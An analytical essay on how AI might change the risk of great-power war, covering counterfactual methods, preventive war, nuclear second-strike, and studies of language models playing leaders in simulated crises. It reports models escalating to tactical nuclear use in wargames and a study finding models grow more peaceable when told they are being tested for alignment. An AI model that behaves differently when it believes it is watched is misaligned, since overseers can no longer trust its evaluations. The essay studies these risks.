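Leaders respond to what they expect AI to become as well as to what it can do now. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China published a plan that year to lead the field by 2030. A comparison world that splits from ours in November 2022 inherits these ambitions. Governments would have had little reason to form them in a world where neural networks never worked.

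The rule above removes fear that AI's progress has produced, because that fear is an effect of AI, but keeps fear that existed before the split, at least until events would have dispelled it. The case where AI stops improving today is harder, because the answer depends on whether people know that it has stopped. If they know, nobody has a reason to start a preventive war over next year's systems. If they don't, governments keep racing towards a breakthrough that will never come, though a few years without progress would presumably calm them.

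The gap between these two versions could be large. Suppose the ten-year risk of great-power war is 6% on the present path, 5.7% if AI stalls and leaders do not realise it, and 5% if it stalls and they do. Further progress then adds one percentage point of risk, of which 0.7 points come from leaders' expectations. Convincing leaders that no country is likely to gain a decisive lead would remove most of the added risk without changing the technology. An estimate that doesn't specify what leaders believe could be off by a factor of three.

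Governments have acted on fear of a technology that did not yet exist. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, though Germany never came close to building one.

### A postwar world without nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for describing a world without AI is the decades-long debate over whether the great powers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that they would have. He thought the memory of the Second World War was frightening enough to deter another, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, the only states able to start one, were content with what they had won. He also argued that Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over direct conquest, and that both governments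 believed a small war could grow into a vast one.

Mueller supports the argument by showing that America's industry alone gave Stalin reason to fear a war. During the Second World War, the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives. Even if Soviet forces had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the United States from mobilising and wearing them down, as it had worn down Japan. Mueller concedes that nuclear war is more terrifying, but he compares the difference to that between jumping from the fiftieth floor and from the fifth, and says that anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will do neither.

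In his reply, *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Robert Jervis accepts that the superpowers had little to gain from war, but denies that the prospect of another conventional world war would have been enough to deter them. Most people in the defeated Axis countries survived, and many later prospered. The victors had reason to think they were better off than if they had given in. With conventional weapons, at least one side can hope for such an outcome, and a government that finds its losses too heavy has time to negotiate. A nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours.

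Jervis also objects, in effect, that Mueller's assumptions are not cotenable. Mueller imagines a world without nuclear weapons in which states still believe that a great war would be long and ruinous. Jervis argues that without nuclear weapons, states would almost surely have put great effort into finding ways to win with smaller losses. Germany found one in 1940 and Israel in 1967, and over several decades one side might well have come to believe that it had found another.

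The objection weakens Mueller's argument but doesn't show that war would have come. The remaining dispute is over how often a government would have believed it could win quickly and acted on that belief. If the annual chance of this was 0.1%, the probability of war over forty years without nuclear weapons would have been about 4%. If it was 1%, the probability would have been about 33%. Neither article provides grounds for choosing between these figures. Two well-informed scholars could agree about many of the forces at work, but they had no way to measure the result.

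Fearon, who uses Mueller's argument as an example, adds that a claim about which cause mattered more needs a second imagined world. To claim that changes in rich societies kept the peace more than nuclear weapons did, Mueller must also describe states that had the weapons but had not become more peaceable, and argue that they might have fought. Similarly, someone who claims that AI matters more to the risk of war than, say, nationalism must describe both a world without AI and a world without nationalism.

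### What the statistics add

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states from the whole international system. Disputes and war were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in minor disputes. This fits the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that states which feel safe from all-out nuclear war are freer to clash at lower levels.

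Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, changed the statistical methods used in earlier work, partly by controlling for previous conflict between the two states. They found that pairs with two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, but an estimate that large usually means that the model was fitted to data with almost no wars. They also found that pairs with one nuclear power had more minor conflicts, but not more wars. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this last result depended heavily on including every pair of states and pooling them all in one regression.

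When researchers estimate the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing pairs of states, their choice of pairs determines the comparison world. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) reports the average level of conflict from 1954 to 2010 on a scale of hostility and severity. It is 0.25 for pairs with two nuclear powers and 0.01 for pairs with none. This 25-fold difference is not a reliable estimate of the weapons' effect, because states with dangerous enemies are the ones most likely to want the bomb. The pairs without nuclear weapons include Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about and so are poor evidence of how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb.

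Bailo and Goldsmith instead use synthetic control. For a pair of countries such as India and Pakistan, this method combines other pairs into a weighted mixture whose history of conflict resembled theirs before they had nuclear weapons. That mixture is the comparison world for the later years. Of the three pairs they studied (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States), only one showed the rise in conventional conflict that the paradox predicts.

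In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) suggest that results have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict. They find that pairs of nuclear powers are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. A technology could therefore change how rivals fight without changing how often they fight directly, and an estimate limited to direct war would miss that change.

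A finding of no significant effect is also weak evidence that nuclear weapons have no effect. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain 1,115 years of observation, summed over all pairs of nuclear powers. If the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan was the only war among them, the observed rate is about 0.09% a year for each pair. A standard 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.002% to 0.5%. The highest rate consistent with the data is therefore more than 200 times the lowest, so nuclear weapons could have prevented many wars or none.

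There is even less evidence to use in the case of AI. The great powers are adopting it at about the same time, so there is no similar pair of powers without AI from which to build a mixture. They also have not fought a war that could show up in the data.

### The comparison that climate researchers can compute

Climate scientists are better off because they can calculate their comparison world with a physical model. They simulate the atmosphere and oceans with the greenhouse gases that people have emitted, simulate them again without those gases, and subtract the second result from the first. The same physical laws govern both runs, and researchers can check the model against past temperatures.

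This advantage does not extend to the political effects of weather. To find out how climate affects armed conflict within countries, Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, used a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting experts' judgements. They interviewed 11 experts at length and then brought them together to discuss their views. The experts' best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. They considered poverty and weak states much more important. On average, they gave a 13% chance that warming of 2°C would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance at 4°C.

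The specialists could say fairly precisely how much warmer the world had become, but their estimates of how much this had influenced conflict still differed by a factor of almost seven. Part of the spread may come from the word "influenced", since a drought can influence a war that would have happened anyway. An elicitation about AI and great-power war would have to ask a more precise question. Its experts would also be judging a much rarer kind of war, with no equivalent of the climate model for estimating what the world without AI looks like.

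### Which worlds are specific enough

A narrow comparison that starts from the present is the easiest to specify, such as the same armed forces over the next five years with and without an AI early-warning system. Leaders, treaties and chip plants can be the same in both cases, and the change is no bigger than the policy decisions that Fearon thinks most likely to pass his test. Such a comparison can support a numerical estimate of that system's effect, but not of the effect of AI as a whole.

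A delay beginning now is the broadest comparison that still seems manageable. It does not change the past, so the analyst has to specify only how long the delay lasts, what causes it, whether leaders know about it and whether chips keep accumulating. An agreed slowdown is equally clear once the analyst specifies who the members are and how they check on one another. A ban on military AI is specific enough if it covers particular uses, such as choosing targets.

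A world with equally advanced AI but no race between rivals is harder to describe consistently, because it needs another source of the money and urgency to develop that AI. An analyst could assume one, or could instead ask what would happen if the rivals became less fearful from today, with the systems that already exist.

A world with no modern AI since 2012 would need about fourteen years of alternative history, in which different companies might have grown rich and different people might have won elections. This gives analysts a lot of room to choose convenient details. Jack Levy observes that political leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that the alternatives would have brought. Similarly, Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics tended to reject the idea that history had nearly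 gone another way when it undermined their preferred view of the past. Writing the comparison world down before estimating its risk limits this freedom but cannot remove it over fourteen years. A single percentage for that world would depend mostly on the history the analyst invented, but analysts can still use the world to examine one route by which AI affects the risk of war at a time, such as whether Taiwan would be safer if its chips mattered less.

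## How could AI make great-power war more likely?

In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of the think tank RAND describe six ways AI could lead to war. AI could give one state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression, or frighten a rival into attacking before that advantage arrives. It could let states fight with fewer casualties and less money. If it caused economic upheaval, leaders might turn the public's anger against a foreign enemy. Military AI systems could start or worsen a crisis by acting in ways nobody intended, and AI advisers could give leaders misleading or overly aggressive advice.

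The researchers called their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. They expect leaders to keep managing crises, and they expect nuclear deterrence, human oversight and international institutions to keep discouraging aggression. But AI could be unlikely to cause a major war and still raise the risk of one considerably. For example, in the earlier table, AI raises the annual hazard by a fifth but adds only about two percentage points of risk over a decade.

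### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state might start a preventive war if it expected its rival to gain a lasting lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to act before that happens. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their prediction that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects." They hope fear of sabotage would deter any government from trying to dominate AI alone. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites their argument as an example of the hype about military AI.

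In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting, apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and analyse three scenarios in which the pressure to act early could lead to war. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

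A state that already had AGI might be more likely to start a preventive war than a state that feared a rival's future monopoly, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. The leading state would know what the technology could do and would be attacking a rival that did not have it yet, while the state behind would have to start a war based on a forecast. Even so, the historical record is somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and decided against it.

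The revised abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares the likelihood of preventive "attacks", while the first version compared the likelihood of preventive "war". The difference matters for any estimate of great-power war because a cyberattack that disabled a data centre would be a preventive attack, but it would count as a great-power war only if the victim retaliated and enough people died.

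The earlier example of two states dividing $100, in which war today is worth $30 to each, shows how sure a leader would have to be of a rival's future lead before attacking made sense. Suppose a bargain next year would give the worried state $10 if its rival gains a decisive lead and $50 if it doesn't. If *q* is the probability of a decisive lead, waiting is worth 50 − 40*q* dollars, so attacking is better only if *q* is above one half. If war would cost each side $60 instead of $20, as it might between nuclear powers, fighting is worth −$10 and waiting is better even if the rival is certain to pull ahead. The example also assumes that a war would settle the dispute. An attack that only delayed the rival's project by a year would be worth less.

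Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that the first state to develop AGI would gain a decisive lead. Modern armies disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, so even the best route through a well-prepared defence brings heavy losses. A brilliant plan can still be risky. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 might have ended with the German army encircled if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. In Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets, and an army that relied on AI-controlled weapons would have to keep replacing those weapons. Nuclear weapons would still protect a state's most important interests. Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely, as long as policymakers agree with this assessment.

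Leaders may not believe their country could live with falling behind in AI, because they seem to regard it as a winner-takes-all contest. The US National Security Strategy declares that AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that states have often lived with large disadvantages in other weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 from 1908 to 1912, and its fleet still fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. But countries can also overestimate how far behind they are. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

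The newsletter Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's research that experts who persuade governments that AI will transform the world may also give them a reason to attack. But if experts don't persuade them, governments will be unprepared. So far, leaders who describe AI as transformative have responded with spending and export controls, and none has used military force against another great power's AI projects.

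### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear-armed states deter one another partly through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They keep some of their missiles on submarines and trucks because these are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by searching huge quantities of satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound for faint traces. A state that thought it could destroy all of its rival's missiles might be tempted to try. The rival might prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous, or it might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

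Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports on a RAND study from that year, which concluded that such a search system can be destabilising even if it doesn't work, as long as others believe it does. The study added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. North Korea might respond by building more launchers, and Russia by building weapons that are harder to detect, such as a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo.

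A successful first strike would have to be almost perfect, because a handful of surviving missiles could kill millions of people. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. Ten launchers would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37%. But independence is a strong assumption, because a single breakthrough in sensors might expose every launcher, or a single trick might hide them all.

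Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study, later argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will also help the side that is hiding. A state can use AI to design better decoys, generate false radio traffic and work out which clues its rival's software relies on. The hider also controls much of what the searcher sees in peacetime, so it can save its best deceptions for a war. If the searcher cannot tell 100 real launchers from 900 decoys, it has to hit all 1,000. It also has to trust software that it could never test against the enemy's wartime behaviour.

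*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a later study by Burdette and other RAND researchers (2026), examines hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The researchers advise the US military to use AI for deception, among other things, which supports Geist's view that hiders stand to gain. But their assessment is preliminary and covers warfare in general, and hiding a brigade for a week is a different problem from hiding a submarine for decades. According to AI Frontiers, recent Chinese war games have also explored how to make an opponent's AI misread the battlefield.

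Geist's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming strike against a great power attractive, but it is less reassuring about how the potential victim will behave. Decoys discourage an attacker by making it unsure which targets are real. However, the defender cannot tell whether they have fooled the attacker's analysts. A government that fears its decoys have failed may put its missiles on higher alert even if the decoys are working. False signals could also cause errors in the early-warning systems that both sides use to confirm that no attack is under way.

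### Less time to decide

Nuclear-armed states have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm that missiles are coming and choose a response. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI for navigation and control, could reduce that time to less than ten minutes by flying around sensors. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and then had time to reconsider them.

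Only part of this danger comes from AI. Russia declared its Avangard glide weapon operational in 2019, and a world without modern AI would probably have similar weapons. The risk of a "flash war" is more plausibly an effect of AI itself. In such a war, each side's automated forces would respond to the other's faster than people could intervene. Nobody knows how likely this is, because two great powers have never used such systems against each other. AI Frontiers predicts that the systems will first meet in a real crisis, since no government will reveal its best ones beforehand.

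A government is much less likely to let AI launch nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that political leaders, especially autocrats, do not want to give away their most important power. But AI could influence the intelligence leaders receive and the options their staff present.

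### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out what advice AI would give by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all the models escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations in Rivera's study were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

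In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in a more elaborate game. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the move was unintended.

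The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

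In 95% of the games, the models on both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as mild as an alert. A model deliberately chose all-out war in one game out of 21. Press reports blurred these very different acts by saying that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, and AI Frontiers repeats that summary. The rate of tactical nuclear use is still startling, given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

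The game's design may explain some of this aggression. Payne modelled the two states loosely on the Cold War and gave one of them a risk-taking leader. The models' instructions described that leader as unpredictable, so Gemini's boasts of unpredictability in the role were partly a result of its instructions. Deadlines also seemed to make escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

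Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models for advice on single decisions. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, five times for each version of a question, giving about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the design of the game or the choice of models probably accounts for much of the rest.

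The models' advice was also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer to a crisis question on all five runs in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences between countries may reflect real strategy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

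Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to order a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The probability of success had the most influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. Safety tests that models recognise as tests could therefore make them look more peaceful than they would be when used by a defence ministry.

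Language has a similar effect on some models. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent with a nuclear strike. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, it recommended launching in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear strikes. The board-game framing probably made the models more likely to recommend launching.

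None of this shows how a real leader would behave. A model does not fear death, defeat or losing office, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people facing the same choices. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national-security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne and to Jensen and colleagues, that study found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their behaviour changed with the details of the scenario.

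Simulations can look more realistic without being better evidence of how leaders would act. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes repeated simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at stake, and nuclear use usually remained limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. But the AI models had been given military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games as background material, which may explain some of the agreement.

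The simulations are better evidence about the advice leaders might receive. To estimate its effect on the risk of war, we would need to compare it with the advice they would get without AI, which can also be aggressive. In 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba. Hawkish advice from a model adds to the danger if it is more hawkish than the advice it replaces, or if leaders find it more convincing.

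### Would people follow the advice?

People sometimes rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when they should follow it (algorithm aversion), and both errors have led to deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system, and the habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues later wrote that the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner before shooting it down in 1988.

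Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to trust its advice, but further knowledge seems to reverse this. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most.

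Future officers seem less easily swayed by advice than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the public. The cadets were also more likely to switch when told that the adviser, whether a person or a machine, had been thoroughly tested.

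The study suggests military education as a possible reason, but a simpler one is that the cadets needed less help, since they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. Neither experiment involved generals or presidents, and recognising an aircraft is much simpler than judging whether a rival is bluffing. The results are most relevant to accidents at the bottom of the chain of command, such as a radar operator mistaking a patrol for an attack. They offer some hope that training can reduce such mistakes, but the experiments did not test whether a president would overrule a machine that predicted an invasion.

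### Fewer lives at stake

Uncrewed aircraft may make crises less dangerous. In war games that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national-security professionals, reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players whose side lost a drone to enemy fire responded with less force than players who lost an aircraft with a crew. They had less reason to retaliate because no airmen had been killed or captured.

Two real incidents fit this pattern. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. These cases are only suggestive, because incidents with crews can end peacefully too. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision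 with an American spy plane, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy.

States could carry out military operations more often if AI made them cheaper and safer, which is why RAND's researchers count lower costs among their six channels. If replacing pilots with machines halved the chance that a clash escalates to war but doubled the number of clashes, the overall risk of war would stay the same. If it tripled the number of clashes, the risk would rise by half. Lin-Greenberg's games measure what happens after a clash, so we cannot use them to estimate how many more clashes there would be.

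The same trade-off arises when great powers support opposite sides in a smaller war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI could make such involvement cheaper and easier to deny, and that AI-generated disinformation could make these wars harder to de-escalate. Overall, it judges that these effects are somewhat likely to raise the probability of great-power war. It leaves several objections open, including that deniable involvement gives a rival an excuse not to respond, and that the Cold War superpowers repeatedly stepped back from confrontations in other people's wars.

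## Does better intelligence make war less likely?

If states sometimes fight because each misjudges the other, as Fearon argued, AI that gives both a clearer view could prevent wars. The best historical test of this idea comes from spy satellites. In *Spying from Space* (2021), Early and Gartzke studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes that killed many people were less likely, by a statistically significant margin, when either state had reconnaissance satellites, and especially when both did.

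Early and Gartzke attribute the result mainly to the loss of surprise. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they point out that Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 depended on a degree of surprise that would be hard to achieve today. A state that knows its rival can see it preparing to attack has a reason to try diplomacy instead, and the rival has less reason to strike first if it expects to see an attack coming.

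Satellites also keep working after the target learns about them. A government that discovers a spy can arrest him, and one that finds hackers in its network can shut them out, but interfering with a satellite could start a war. This affects how states use what they learn. If a secret source reveals a gap in an enemy's defences, mentioning it in negotiations would give the enemy a chance to close it, so it is tempting to save the secret for an attack. A weakness that both sides can see, and that the weaker side cannot quickly fix, is more likely to lead to concessions. Early and Gartzke think researchers have found so few links between military technology and war because governments take new technology into account when they bargain, so much of its effect appears in the deals they make.

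The main difficulty with the study is that states with satellites differ from other states in many ways. Early and Gartzke controlled for differences such as power, distance, alliances and continuing rivalries. But the first three states to operate reconnaissance satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons, and no other state had such satellites for most of the Cold War. The study's strongest finding, for pairs in which both states had satellites, therefore relies heavily on a few pairs that were also deterring each other with nuclear weapons, so the effects of satellites and nuclear weapons are hard to separate statistically. As with nuclear weapons, the states that most want satellites may be those with dangerous enemies, which could hide part of the satellites' effect.

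Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a hard test of the theory. That January, in an article for the political science site Good Authority, Early and Gartzke wrote that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine, and that the size of the invasion it would need "could give Putin pause". Russia invaded the next month. In a later article for 360info, they wrote that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, and that satellite images had helped Ukraine find Russian columns and helped other countries agree on sanctions.

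One failure does not refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows the limits of satellite photographs. Russia openly used its troops to back up demands, and many observers thought it was bluffing. Early and Gartzke had themselves warned that satellites show what a state is doing but not why. Satellites also could not show Moscow how hard Ukrainians would fight.

### The missile gap

Satellites helped to correct the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The belief took hold after the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957. US agencies had very little information about the Soviet Union. Their best maps of some Soviet regions dated from Tsarist times, according to Muszyński-Sulima (2023) in *Cold War in Space*. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attribute the mistake to Soviet secrecy and deception, poor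 intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests.

Early in 1960, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put the number of intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers by mid-1961 at 140 to 200. That August, the United States recovered its first photographs from the Corona satellite. By September 1961, US agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961), which meant that the missile gap favoured the United States.

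The correction came thirteen months after the first successful Corona flight, not one month after, as Muszyński-Sulima has it. By then the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. The Air Force still disagreed with the other agencies. It thought the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, while the others expected 75 to 125 by that date. Some of the news was also bad, because the photographs confirmed that the Soviet Union had a large force of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

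Earlier evidence had less effect because the US government could not use it publicly. From 1956, photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed that a feared "bomber gap" did not exist. But the flights violated Soviet airspace, so President Eisenhower had to keep them secret, and many members of Congress doubted figures whose source they did not know. Corona was secret too, but in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly announced that the United States was well ahead.

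It is less clear that knowing the truth made war less likely. Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona ended serious talk in Washington of a preventive strike, but Eisenhower's government had formally rejected preventive war by early 1955, more than five years before the first Corona satellite photographs. Better intelligence also created a new temptation to strike first. During the Berlin Crisis of 1961, as officials learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack that might destroy them, but President Kennedy did not order it.

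Some historians believe the public exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. In that crisis, satellite images had a calming effect because they showed Kennedy that the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe were not making major preparations for war. Accurate intelligence can therefore reassure the side that learns it is ahead and alarm the side whose weakness it exposes, so its effect on the risk of war depends on how both sides react.

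### Which AI tools are like satellites?

If Early and Gartzke are right, AI is most likely to prevent wars when it keeps working after the rival knows about it. One example is software that counts aircraft or ships in commercial satellite images. A government can announce that it is watching and publish the pictures, and its rival still cannot easily hide an army. AI also lets states without large intelligence agencies do the counting. In a limited test, Early and Gartzke found evidence that commercial imagery, widely available since about 2000, has already made aggression less likely.

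A rival that discovers AI has broken into its computers will repair the flaw, and one that learns software is predicting its moves from intercepted messages can change its codes or behave less predictably. A state may therefore prefer to keep what it learns in these ways secret and save it for an attack.

Many tools are partly open and partly secret. Everyone knows that satellites are overhead, but a rival may not know what AI can find in the images. If software can locate a hidden command post from tyre tracks and the timing of deliveries, publishing the result would show the rival which traces to cover up. AI could therefore make satellites more like secret espionage and weaken their pacifying effect. Early and Gartzke's data cannot settle the question, because they end in 2010, when people still did most of the image interpretation.

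Satellites also reveal little about AI itself, because a photograph can show a data centre but not the abilities of the models inside it. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), peace prevails when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any large, rapid build-up. If a state can hide its investments, it may try to finish a new capability before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up. Better pictures of tanks and missiles would therefore do little to reduce the risk of war between states that mainly fear each other's AI.

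### Knowing what victory would be worth

Governments can also misjudge what winning would be worth to them. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies what happens when each side in a confrontation gets a better estimate of that value but learns nothing new about its rival.

In the model, two sides escalate until one gives in or a disaster, such as a nuclear war, strikes both. Neither knows at what point disaster will come. The side that gives in first gets a payoff of 1, the other gets 1 plus its benefit from winning, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Each side has a private estimate of its own benefit. At every moment, it multiplies that estimate by the chance that its rival is about to give in, and compares the result with the chance of a disaster, which would take away the 1 it could get by giving in. It gives in once the expected loss exceeds the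 expected gain.

If both sides put the same value *v* on winning, the probability of peace, meaning that one side gives in before disaster, is 2/(2 + *v*). This is 0.8 when *v* is 0.5 and 0.286 when *v* is 5. Higher stakes make peace less likely because both sides hold out for longer. Higher stakes can even leave both sides worse off. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, when the average benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the probability of peace falls from 0.873 to 0.806 and each side's expected payoff from 1.155 to 1.120.

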